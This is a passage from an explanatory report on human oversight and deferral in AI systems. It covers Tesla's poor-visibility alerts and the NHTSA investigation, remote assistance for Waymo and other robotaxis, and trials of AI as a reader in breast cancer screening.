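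A detector cannot catch some errors because the input looks normal. In the two-pixel scanner example, a patient with a small lesion and a healthy patient produced exactly the same measurement. Nothing in that familiar measurement would lower the network's confidence when it returns the healthy image for the patient with the lesion. A hospital can guard against this only by working out beforehand which details the scanner cannot distinguish.

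### Tesla's detection of poor visibility

Tesla's FSD (Supervised) has a simple form of deferral. It relies entirely on cameras, which glare, fog or dust can blind. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system" that is supposed to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. In October 2024, after four reported crashes, NHTSA began investigating whether it does. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA's summary of the first stage of the investigation, raises concerns that the system fails to detect these conditions or to warn drivers appropriately.

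On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which covers about 3.2 million cars. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and was examining six more. According to NHTSA, in the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Each time, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The network's error and the failure to report it thus had the same cause, which is the worst case for any method of deferral.

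A late alert is almost as useless as none, because drivers need a few seconds to respond. The car therefore has to react as soon as it detects fog, before it fails to identify something in it. Even then, the driver may do little better than the car. If the fog hides everything beyond 100 metres and the car needs 150 metres to stop, as in the earlier motorway example, an attentive driver would also hit a stationary lorry unless the car had already slowed down. The driver has more of an advantage in glare, because they can lower the sun visor.

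FSD is a Level 2 system, so its driver has to watch the road whether or not an alert appears. (A driverless taxi may instead send a question to remote staff.) Even so, the alert may be more than an extra precaution. In its letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they were responsible for stepping in. The agency also asks Tesla whether several public statements are accurate. In one of them, chief executive Elon Musk answered a complaint about fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this has little reason to watch for the cameras' limits.

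Several of the letter's 24 requests concern the balance between missed warnings and false alarms. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. A quieter alert annoys people less when it is unnecessary, but it is easier to overlook, and drivers respond more slowly to a purely visual request. The agency also asks at what confidence the system issues an alert, how soon it does so after visibility deteriorates, and whether changes that reduced needless braking made the system miss more real hazards.

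Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to the company's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also said that a newer technique, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. If so, it would prevent errors caused by glare instead of detecting them, though fog and dust would remain a problem. When NHTSA opened its engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it had concerns about the updated version too. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, so there may have been more than nine.

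Outsiders cannot check much of Tesla's side of the case. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), the company argued that its answers, if published, would help competitors and could be used to damage its brand. A later set of answers has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). One document Tesla handed over is titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA has asked for everything connected with it, because it may show what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone.

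Condon (2026) reported in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that the investigation was still open in August 2026 and could lead to a recall of the 3.2 million cars. Tesla originally had until 12 August to reply to the letter, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on the individual crashes, the design of the alerts and the radar document. The 12 August deadline still applied to two other requests that matter for judging deferral: how often the detection system misses poor visibility or reports it wrongly, and how many miles Tesla's cars drive each month with FSD on.

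## Remote human help for driverless cars

A driverless taxi has no driver to alert when its system has low confidence in what to do. It can keep driving, stop, or send a question to someone in an office, possibly on another continent. That person usually sees the car's surroundings only once the question arrives, and may be helping a different car a minute later.

### Advice, driving and monitoring

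"Remote operator" covers jobs that place very different demands on people. In remote assistance, a person gives a driverless vehicle information or advice while the vehicle drives itself. In remote driving, also called teleoperation, the person steers, accelerates and brakes over a data connection. In remote monitoring, the person watches one or more vehicles for trouble without waiting for a request.

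Remote monitoring has the same weaknesses as supervising a Level 2 car, plus a delay and a narrower view. Remote assistance is a form of deferral, so the person needs to be alert only when a question comes in. Interiano (2026) compares the people who assist Aurora's driverless lorries to the dispatchers who already advise human drivers, in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, a reply to an inquiry by US senator Edward Markey.

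### Decisions the car has to make alone

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and the company's American centres, and 250 milliseconds for its centres abroad. A picture has to reach the person and an answer has to come back, so 0.3 or 0.5 seconds pass even if the person answers instantly. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car covers 4 to 7 metres in that time. People also need time to understand the scene. If the whole exchange takes five seconds, the car covers about 70 metres.

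A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 illustrates the limit of remote help. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near her school and quickly crossed the road between two stationary vehicles. An empty Waymo car was approaching at 27 kilometres an hour. It braked by itself but still hit her, causing minor injuries. A remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services only after the collision, and later directed the car to the kerb. If someone had been watching the video, the car would have travelled more than 2 metres during the transmission delay, before that person could begin to react.

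The car therefore has to brake, swerve and keep its distance without human help. It also has to determine on its own when to request help, and under remote assistance nobody is watching for errors that don't trigger a request.

### How Waymo's remote assistance works

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the arrangement in the company's reply to Markey. When the car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a specific request to a pool of remote agents. The request goes to an available agent trained and certified for that type of question. Some requests are as simple as checking whether a passenger has left the car or whether the seats are clean. In other cases, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle.

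The car remains in control while it waits, and McNamara says it resolves the vast majority of requests itself. It can also send a request when its confidence is already high enough to proceed, as an extra check. If the agent answers, the car decides whether to use the advice. The exchange takes seconds on average, and the agent then returns to the pool. A more experienced team in the United States handles collisions, the police and towing.

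In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which provided more than 400,000 rides a week. About half of the agents were in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. With roughly 43 cars per agent, they could not continuously supervise every car, and McNamara states that they do not try to.

Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a fast lane beside the shoulder, a specially trained agent can move it forward at about 3 kilometres an hour with the wheels at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used this tool outside training.

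### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026, asking what their remote staff do, where they work and how often they intervene. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office, compares the replies and some later correspondence. The table combines that comparison with the companies' letters.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work | One-way delay |
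|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path and, as a last resort, drive slowly | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
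| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet and advise when asked | United States | At worst 333 ms |

Tesla is the only one of the seven to describe remote driving as part of its service. Its staff may take direct control after everything else has failed, at up to 16 kilometres an hour. Tesla says this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Markey's office cites research suggesting that remote driving can become dangerous with a delay of 300 milliseconds. In that time a car covers 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit and 9 metres at 108 kilometres an hour, so the low limit removes much of the danger.

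Zoox is harder to classify. Its lawyer, Christopher Nalevanko, writes that staff monitor the robotaxis but are not "in the loop" until a car asks for help. They would be on the loop if Zoox expected them to notice problems before then, but Nalevanko doesn't mention such a duty.

Working conditions also differ between companies. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility requires a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes' work. Half of Waymo's agents hold Philippine driving licences, and Markey's office objects that the tests for these licences do not cover American road rules. McNamara answers that Waymo trains the agents in local rules. The office also criticises the longer communication delay from the Philippines, but an extra tenth of a second each way matters little when a stationary car is waiting several seconds for advice.

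None of the seven disclosed how often its cars need help. McNamara argues that the number of requests would reveal little about Waymo's driving, because the car usually resolves the question before a person answers, and that publishing the number would help competitors. The first point is reasonable, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's plan, a figure that would exclude questions the car resolved alone. Motional came closest to an answer, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. These are shares of the total, so they do not show whether the total has fallen.

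Regulators could not judge the safety of the advice without also knowing how often the agents are wrong. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is preparing legislation. There are no federal standards for remote assistance.

### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on what happened next.

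An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo car's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

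The deferral had worked. The system identified a doubtful case, sent the right question to a remote agent and kept the car stopped while it waited, so time was not the problem. The agent then gave the wrong answer, which made the outcome worse. Because the car had been behaving correctly until then, the mistake resembles a false override more than a failure to correct an error.

The NTSB has not established why the agent answered "No". Markey's office asks whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, and whether the agent held an American licence. An outdated picture seems unlikely, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove away. The agent was in Michigan, so the distance to the Philippines played no part. The findings do not include what the agent could see, so it is impossible to tell whether the agent was careless or had a poor view. Five other vehicles passed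 the same bus, so a human driver would not necessarily have done better.

All seven companies told Markey that their cars would not follow dangerous advice. This is plausible when the car's own sensors contradict the advice. McNamara gives the example of a Waymo car that delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected an approaching cyclist. In Austin, however, the car needed help determining what the bus's signals required it to do, and a check for obstacles cannot catch a wrong answer to that kind of question. A car that could reliably detect the wrong answer probably would not have needed help in the first place.

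A car could still treat the answer as evidence instead of an instruction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car estimates a 70% chance that the signals are active and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. In 1,000 cases like this, the signals are active in 700, and the agents wrongly answer "No" in 14 of them. They correctly answer "No" in 294 of the other 300. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is therefore 14 / 308, or about 4.5%. The car should keep waiting if driving past children who are boarding is more than 21 times as bad as a needless wait, which it surely is. Waymo could also send such questions to a second agent, though this would help less if both had the same poor view.

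The Austin incident is one of a series, most of which may not have involved a remote agent. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update the software that handles school buses. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update was adequate, because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said it had finished installing it. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, counts 19 violations reported by schools in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026.

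### When many cars ask at once

The number of people a company needs depends on how often its cars request help and how long each answer takes. For example, if 3,000 cars each sent one request an hour and each request took an agent 30 seconds, they would create 90,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep 25 people busy. If the requests are unrelated, demand will vary, but more than 40 people will rarely be needed at once, so a staff of 70 would be ample.

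Suppose instead that all the cars meet the same difficulty at the same time and each sends ten requests an hour. Answering them all would occupy 250 people. The 70 agents, working as quickly and accurately as before, can answer only 140 requests a minute, so each of the 3,000 cars gets an answer about every 21 minutes. If a car drives for six minutes after each answer, then sends another request and stops until it is answered, it spends the other 15 minutes waiting. At any moment, roughly 2,150 cars are standing still.

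Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 cars there. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The outage also caused what the company calls a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the resulting backlog delayed the answers. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Chinmay Jain of Waymo told city supervisors that the early stages had gone fairly smoothly and that the requests built up into the evening.

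ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. People had to move more than 60 cars by hand. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders during the outage, and one caller waited 53 minutes. A stopped car may be safe for its passenger but still endanger others if it blocks a fire engine.

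Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". More agents would have shortened the queue but might not have cleared the streets. An analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents freed them mattered, and a system that handles each car's request separately may struggle to get that order right. The outage also disrupted mobile networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes, and a car that has lost its connection cannot receive advice however many agents are on duty.

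Waymo's main remedy is to give its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. In effect, the cars will request help less often, which reduces the backlog but leaves more crossings to the network alone. This is sensible if the agents had nearly always confirmed what the car was about to do, but Waymo has not published how often they did. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that the episode shows a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

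### The safety record without a driver

Waymo's crash record is good despite these failures. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, gives the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in similar conditions, 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

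An independent analysis of earlier data found a very similar result for injuries. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report even trivial crashes during that period, but people report only some of theirs, so the researchers read the reports and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

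Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though on a small number of miles. The researchers relied on short written accounts to decide which crashes counted, so some of their decisions could be wrong. But people fail to report about half of all crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are unless researchers correct for it. The study, *Rise of the machines*, also reports that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than people did, a difference that is hard to explain by reporting habits alone.

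Waymo's results are stronger evidence of safety than those for Level 2 systems in older cars, where the IIHS found no clear benefit. The cars and roads differ too much for a direct comparison, but Waymo's results at least show that removing the driver does not have to make a car more dangerous. They apply only to Waymo, since other companies do not publish their driverless miles.

The record also can't be used to separate the network's contribution from that of the remote staff, because both were available on every mile. It covers too little distance to support firm conclusions about deaths, since human drivers would have had only three or four fatal crashes over the same distance at the American average. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so miles from several years ago may be weak evidence about the current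 system.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash, such as when the car passed the school bus in Austin. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another tried to get around police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, saying they were an "imminent hazard to public safety" there. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

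It was the second such pause of 2026. After similar incidents in May, Waymo had made corrections and gradually restored the service from late July. Remote assistance could have prevented the November incidents only if the cars had recognised early enough that they should ask about the closure. At 105 kilometres an hour, a car travels nearly 300 metres in ten seconds, and stopping in a freeway lane to wait for advice is dangerous. California will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Its taxis still provide more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. Waymo is also still testing on freeways, but with specialists behind the wheel, the same role that Uber's test driver had in Tempe.

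## Medical imaging and review when there is time

Breast screening comes close to meeting all the conditions for human backup. Women already wait days for their results, so the radiologist has time to look carefully. The radiologist also sees the X-ray itself, not an image constructed by a network. Outside the United States, two people usually read every mammogram. Biopsies and years of follow-up show who had cancer, so a programme can count its own errors and those of its software.

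### How a screening programme works

In double reading, two readers judge each mammogram, and colleagues settle disagreements in a step called arbitration. If the mammogram still looks suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women through screening in Germany. For every 1,000 women, doctors recalled 42, recommended a biopsy for 10 and diagnosed cancer in 6. Most recalls are therefore false alarms. They cause worry and expense, but further tests correct them. A missed cancer gets no further test and stays unnoticed until it causes symptoms or shows up at the next screening, usually two or three years later.

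An interval cancer is one diagnosed between screening rounds, after an all-clear. Some interval cancers have grown since the mammogram, and others were already visible on it. A fall in interval cancers is better evidence that a programme is catching harmful cancers than a rise in detected cancers is. Some of the additional cancers detected may grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, which is known as overdiagnosis.

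### What a person can still catch

An AI system can enter this process at several points, and each leaves people with different errors to catch.

| Use of AI | If the AI misses a cancer | If the AI raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reader after two people | Two people have already looked | A reviewer can dismiss it |
| Replaces the second reader | The first reader can still flag it | Arbitrators can dismiss it |
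| Sorts mammograms by risk | One person looks instead of two | Two people look |
| Clears normal mammograms | Nobody looks | People read the mammogram as usual |
| Decides confident cases, passes on uncertain ones | Nobody looks if the AI is confident | Tests after the recall correct it |

People or later tests can correct false alarms under every arrangement in the table. The arrangements differ mainly in how many people look at a mammogram that the AI labels normal.

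### AI as a second reader

Replacing the second reader with AI halves the number of human readings, but someone then has to settle disagreements between the first reader and the AI. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this step with old mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres. They combined the first reader's original decision with a Google system's decision, and 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated the cases that needed it. The same readers also arbitrated cases from the original pairs of human readers. The women had been followed for 39 months, so the researchers knew which of them later developed cancer.

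| Share of cancers flagged | Two people, before and after arbitration | Person and AI, before and after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Found at that screening | 100% → 93% | 99% → 92% |
| Appeared before the next screening | 15% → 6% | 32% → 9% |
| Found at the next screening | 13% → 6% | 34% → 8% |

The AI had flagged many cancers years before they were diagnosed, but the arbitrators dismissed most of these warnings. In all, they overruled the AI in 93 cases in which the woman had cancer or would soon be diagnosed with it. They also correctly dismissed 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms, or about 25 for each cancer they dismissed. By the standard of condition 5, overruling the AI did more good than harm unless losing a chance of early detection is more than about 25 times as bad as a needless recall, which it may well be.

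However, in 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the location of the cancer was known, the AI had marked only the wrong places, so a recall might not have found the cancer. Final accuracy was about the same for one person with AI as for two people, and the researchers estimated that using AI reduced reading time by roughly 40%.

Doctors can also respond to such a warning by ordering a different test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on the ScreenTrustMRI trial of women whose mammograms looked normal but whose risk the AI rated as high. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who also had an MRI was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. An MRI gives doctors new information, whereas an arbitrator re-examines a mammogram in which the readers saw nothing.

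The most cautious option is to keep both readers and add AI as a third. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, did this for 10,889 women in the Aberdeen region. The AI's opinion stayed hidden until the two readers had finished, and people then reviewed the 1,345 mammograms that only the AI had flagged. Most reviews took less than 30 seconds. The reviewers recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers beyond the 106 that ordinary screening had found. If the AI misses a cancer, the two readers' decision is unchanged, but this arrangement doesn't save them any work.

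### Sorting mammograms by risk

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious findings for them. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises the earlier results, in which screening with AI required 44% less reading work and detected 29% more cancers.

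Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for 105,934 women.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
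| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI does not raise the rate of interval cancers by 20% or more. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met this goal. The difference was only about 11 women, which is too few to establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from detecting more cancers, some of which may have been harmless. The published percentages imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. If it had found 260 in both groups, the drop in interval cancers alone would have raised sensitivity to only 76%. However, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are the main concern in overdiagnosis.

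A radiologist still read every mammogram in the MASAI trial, so the trial is evidence for removing the second reader from low-risk cases, but it did not test removing both readers.

### Clearing normal mammograms

In PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, software tagged 57% of mammograms as normal, but radiologists still read them. The software also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious mammograms. The radiologist first judged the mammogram without help. If they saw nothing suspicious, an alert showed them where to look again, and they could accept or reject it.

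After statistical adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The adjustment raised AI's advantage in cancer detection from about 8% to 17.6%. It was needed because radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI. Some read the "normal" ones with it and then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the difficult cases tended to end up in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways and got similar results, but a randomised trial would not have needed this correction.

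Radiologists accepted 1,077 safety-net alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all cancers in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that they would have been missed without the alerts. That claim is probably too strong, because the other reader might have flagged some of these cancers.

Radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms had been tagged as normal in the AI group, and found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms with that tag. At the average reading time in the study, two readers would spend about 170 hours on these mammograms for each cancer found, compared with about two and a half hours for each cancer found among the other mammograms. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

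A careful reader might have found more than these 20 cancers. In the group without AI, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the software had tagged as normal without their knowledge, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 in the AI group. The numbers are small and the women were not randomly assigned to the groups, so chance or differences between the women could explain the gap. But the label "normal" may also have led radiologists to look less closely.

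### Passing on uncertain mammograms

PRAIM grew out of an earlier study of deferral, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022). The researchers set two thresholds for a network's score. The network classified a mammogram as normal if the score was below the lower threshold and as suspicious if it was above the upper one, and passed the rest to a radiologist. They tested this on old mammograms from two screening sites that had supplied no training data.

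| | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI, with uncertain cases passed to a radiologist | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was worse than a radiologist overall but better on the cases where it was confident, so it improved the result while handling about 63% of normal mammograms by itself. The only cancers in the test were those found by double reading, so the figures exclude any that both readers missed. The study was also a simulation, in which nobody saw or reacted to the AI's output.

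*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) uses learning to defer with finished commercial systems that nobody can retrain. Its method, CoDoC, needs only the AI's confidence score, the doctor's opinion and the true diagnosis for each of a set of past cases. From these it estimates whether the AI or the doctor is more likely to be right at each confidence score. It smooths the estimates because a small set of cases contains few cancers, and the score thresholds for deferring would otherwise fit chance patterns in those cases.

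On British mammograms, one version of CoDoC gave false alarms for 3.1% of healthy women, compared with 3.9% for double reading, without finding fewer cancers. It also needed about two-thirds fewer human readings. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it did better than both the AI and the doctors for three of five commercial systems. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no rule based on the AI's confidence score could have significantly improved the results. A hospital therefore has to test deferral with the product it intends to buy. These results come from old images, so they do not show how doctors would behave if they received only the cases that the AI referred to them.

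### How doctors weigh the AI's advice

In all of these arrangements, fixed rules determine whose judgment counts at least part of the time. Results are less encouraging when doctors must decide for themselves how to combine a prediction with their own opinion. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, although information that the AI lacked did.

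Agarwal and colleagues find that radiologists give the AI's predictions too little weight and mistakenly treat them as independent of their own information. To illustrate the first mistake with invented numbers, suppose a disease has a 50% chance of being present before the X-ray is read, and the doctor's reading makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour. The AI, using separate evidence, puts the odds at 9 to 1 against. The combined odds are 4 × 1/9, or 4 to 9, which is a probability of 31%. A doctor who gives the AI half its proper weight multiplies by the square root of 1/9 instead, gets odds of 4 to 3, and still believes that the patient probably has the disease.

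Now suppose the AI also gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour. If its evidence were separate from the doctor's, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, or 94%. But if both judgments rest on the same faint shadow, the AI's agreement adds no information and the probability is still 80%. A doctor who treats the two judgments as separate evidence will therefore be too confident.

Radiologists can underweight AI and still be misled by its wrong suggestions, as other experiments found, because even half the proper weight is enough to pull a doctor towards a wrong answer. It is also too little to get the full benefit of a right one. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. They report the same two mistakes in their revision of August 2026.

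In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of assistance varied widely among 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays. Years of experience, specialty and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict the effect, and weaker radiologists did not consistently benefit more. A hospital that wants to give assistance only to the doctors who benefit may therefore struggle to identify them. The AI's errors had a strong influence, since wrong predictions made the radiologists less accurate.

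### Why screening programmes do better

The type of task does not explain the difference. Wrong suggestions also misled readers in experiments with mammograms, even though readers in screening answer a narrow question about standard images, which should make advice easier to use.

How the cases were selected explains more. In the Nottingham experiment described earlier, readers using the AI overlooked about another third of the cancers it had missed, but the researchers had deliberately included many such cancers. In PRAIM, the AI had tagged as "normal" only 45 of the 2,881 cancers that doctors diagnosed, or 1.6%. If AI caused readers to overlook another third of these, the programme would miss about 0.5% of its cancers, far fewer than the safety net seems to have added. Advice can therefore help the programme as a whole even if it does harm whenever it is wrong. However, this does not fully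 explain why Agarwal and colleagues found no benefit on average.

Results depend on the workflow as well as the quality of the network. In the study by Leibig and colleagues, the network did worse than a radiologist when it decided every case, but it improved the result when it decided only the cases it was confident about. The Aberdeen study shows the effect of workflow more directly because it compared 17 uses of one AI system on the same women. Three of them appear below, with changes relative to ordinary double reading. All but the first are simulations.

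| Use of the AI | Cancers found | Recalls | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reader after two people | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | One fewer | −5.8% | −44% |
| Replaces the second reader when it and the first see nothing, and also serves as an extra reader | +10.4% | −0.8% | Up to −31% |

The uses also differed in how suspicious a mammogram had to be for the AI to flag it, so the workflow is not the only cause. But unlike a doctor who receives a single prediction, a programme can choose that threshold.

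The workflow seems to best explain most of the difference. In PRAIM and Aberdeen, readers formed their own opinion before they saw the AI's warning, which preserves some of the benefit of independent errors. Forming an opinion first is not essential, since readers in MASAI saw the AI's marks as a support and that trial also did well. In London, arbitrators had to weigh the AI's assessment against their own, and most of the AI's early detections were lost, much as the work of Agarwal and colleagues would suggest. No trial has randomly assigned the same doctors and the same AI to different workflows, so this explanation remains an inference.

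Programmes also correct errors that no reader could detect from a single false alarm, such as a badly set recall threshold. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors many outputs and adjusts the system. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of systemic oversight. The researchers ran Google's system alongside ordinary screening at 12 London sites, without letting it affect any patient. At one of the two services, it flagged 11.3% of women for recall, against 3.8% for the first reader; at the other, it flagged 12.3%, against 5.3%. The researchers had set the threshold using images from 2016, and both the X-ray machines and the readers' habits had changed by 2023. They noticed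 the problem after about two weeks and raised the threshold, which brought the AI's recall rates down to 6.7% and 10%.

### Whether anyone should read what the AI has cleared

AI can now outperform a single reader. On old mammograms from 115,973 British women, Kelly and colleagues found that the AI flagged 54.1% of cancers, including those discovered only later, while the first reader flagged 43.7%. The AI cleared 94.3% of healthy women and the first reader 95.2%. Human backup is meant to improve accuracy, so the argument for it fails if the reviewer makes the AI's output less accurate, as often happens when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer.

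In *AI Reads First*, Robin Blackstone (2026), a doctor, argues forcefully for AI in response to two radiologists who want it to do their paperwork while people go on reading the images. She thinks this is backwards, because missed cancers come from reading, not paperwork. There are also too few people to read the images. Warren and colleagues cite a 30% shortage of radiologists in Britain, which they expect to reach 40% by 2028. PRAIM's radiologists would need 170 hours to find one cancer among the cleared mammograms, and that time might save more lives elsewhere. The healthy women among the 1,905 whom they recalled would also have avoided needless tests.

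Blackstone relies on MASAI, however, in which people read every mammogram. The evidence for leaving some unread consists mostly of simulations, and four considerations count against going further for now:

- A radiologist's mistakes affect the women whose mammograms that radiologist reads. A weakness in one widely used system can affect every site that uses it.
- The AI cannot read everything. Google's system excluded 8.7% of the London women, for example because they had implants, so programmes still need skilled readers. If those readers see far fewer mammograms, they may lose some of their skill.
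- Some of the AI's advantage may not help patients. Of the interval cancers it flagged in the study by Kelly and colleagues, it marked the exact spot in only 58%.
- An increase in missed cancers is much harder to notice than an increase in false alarms.

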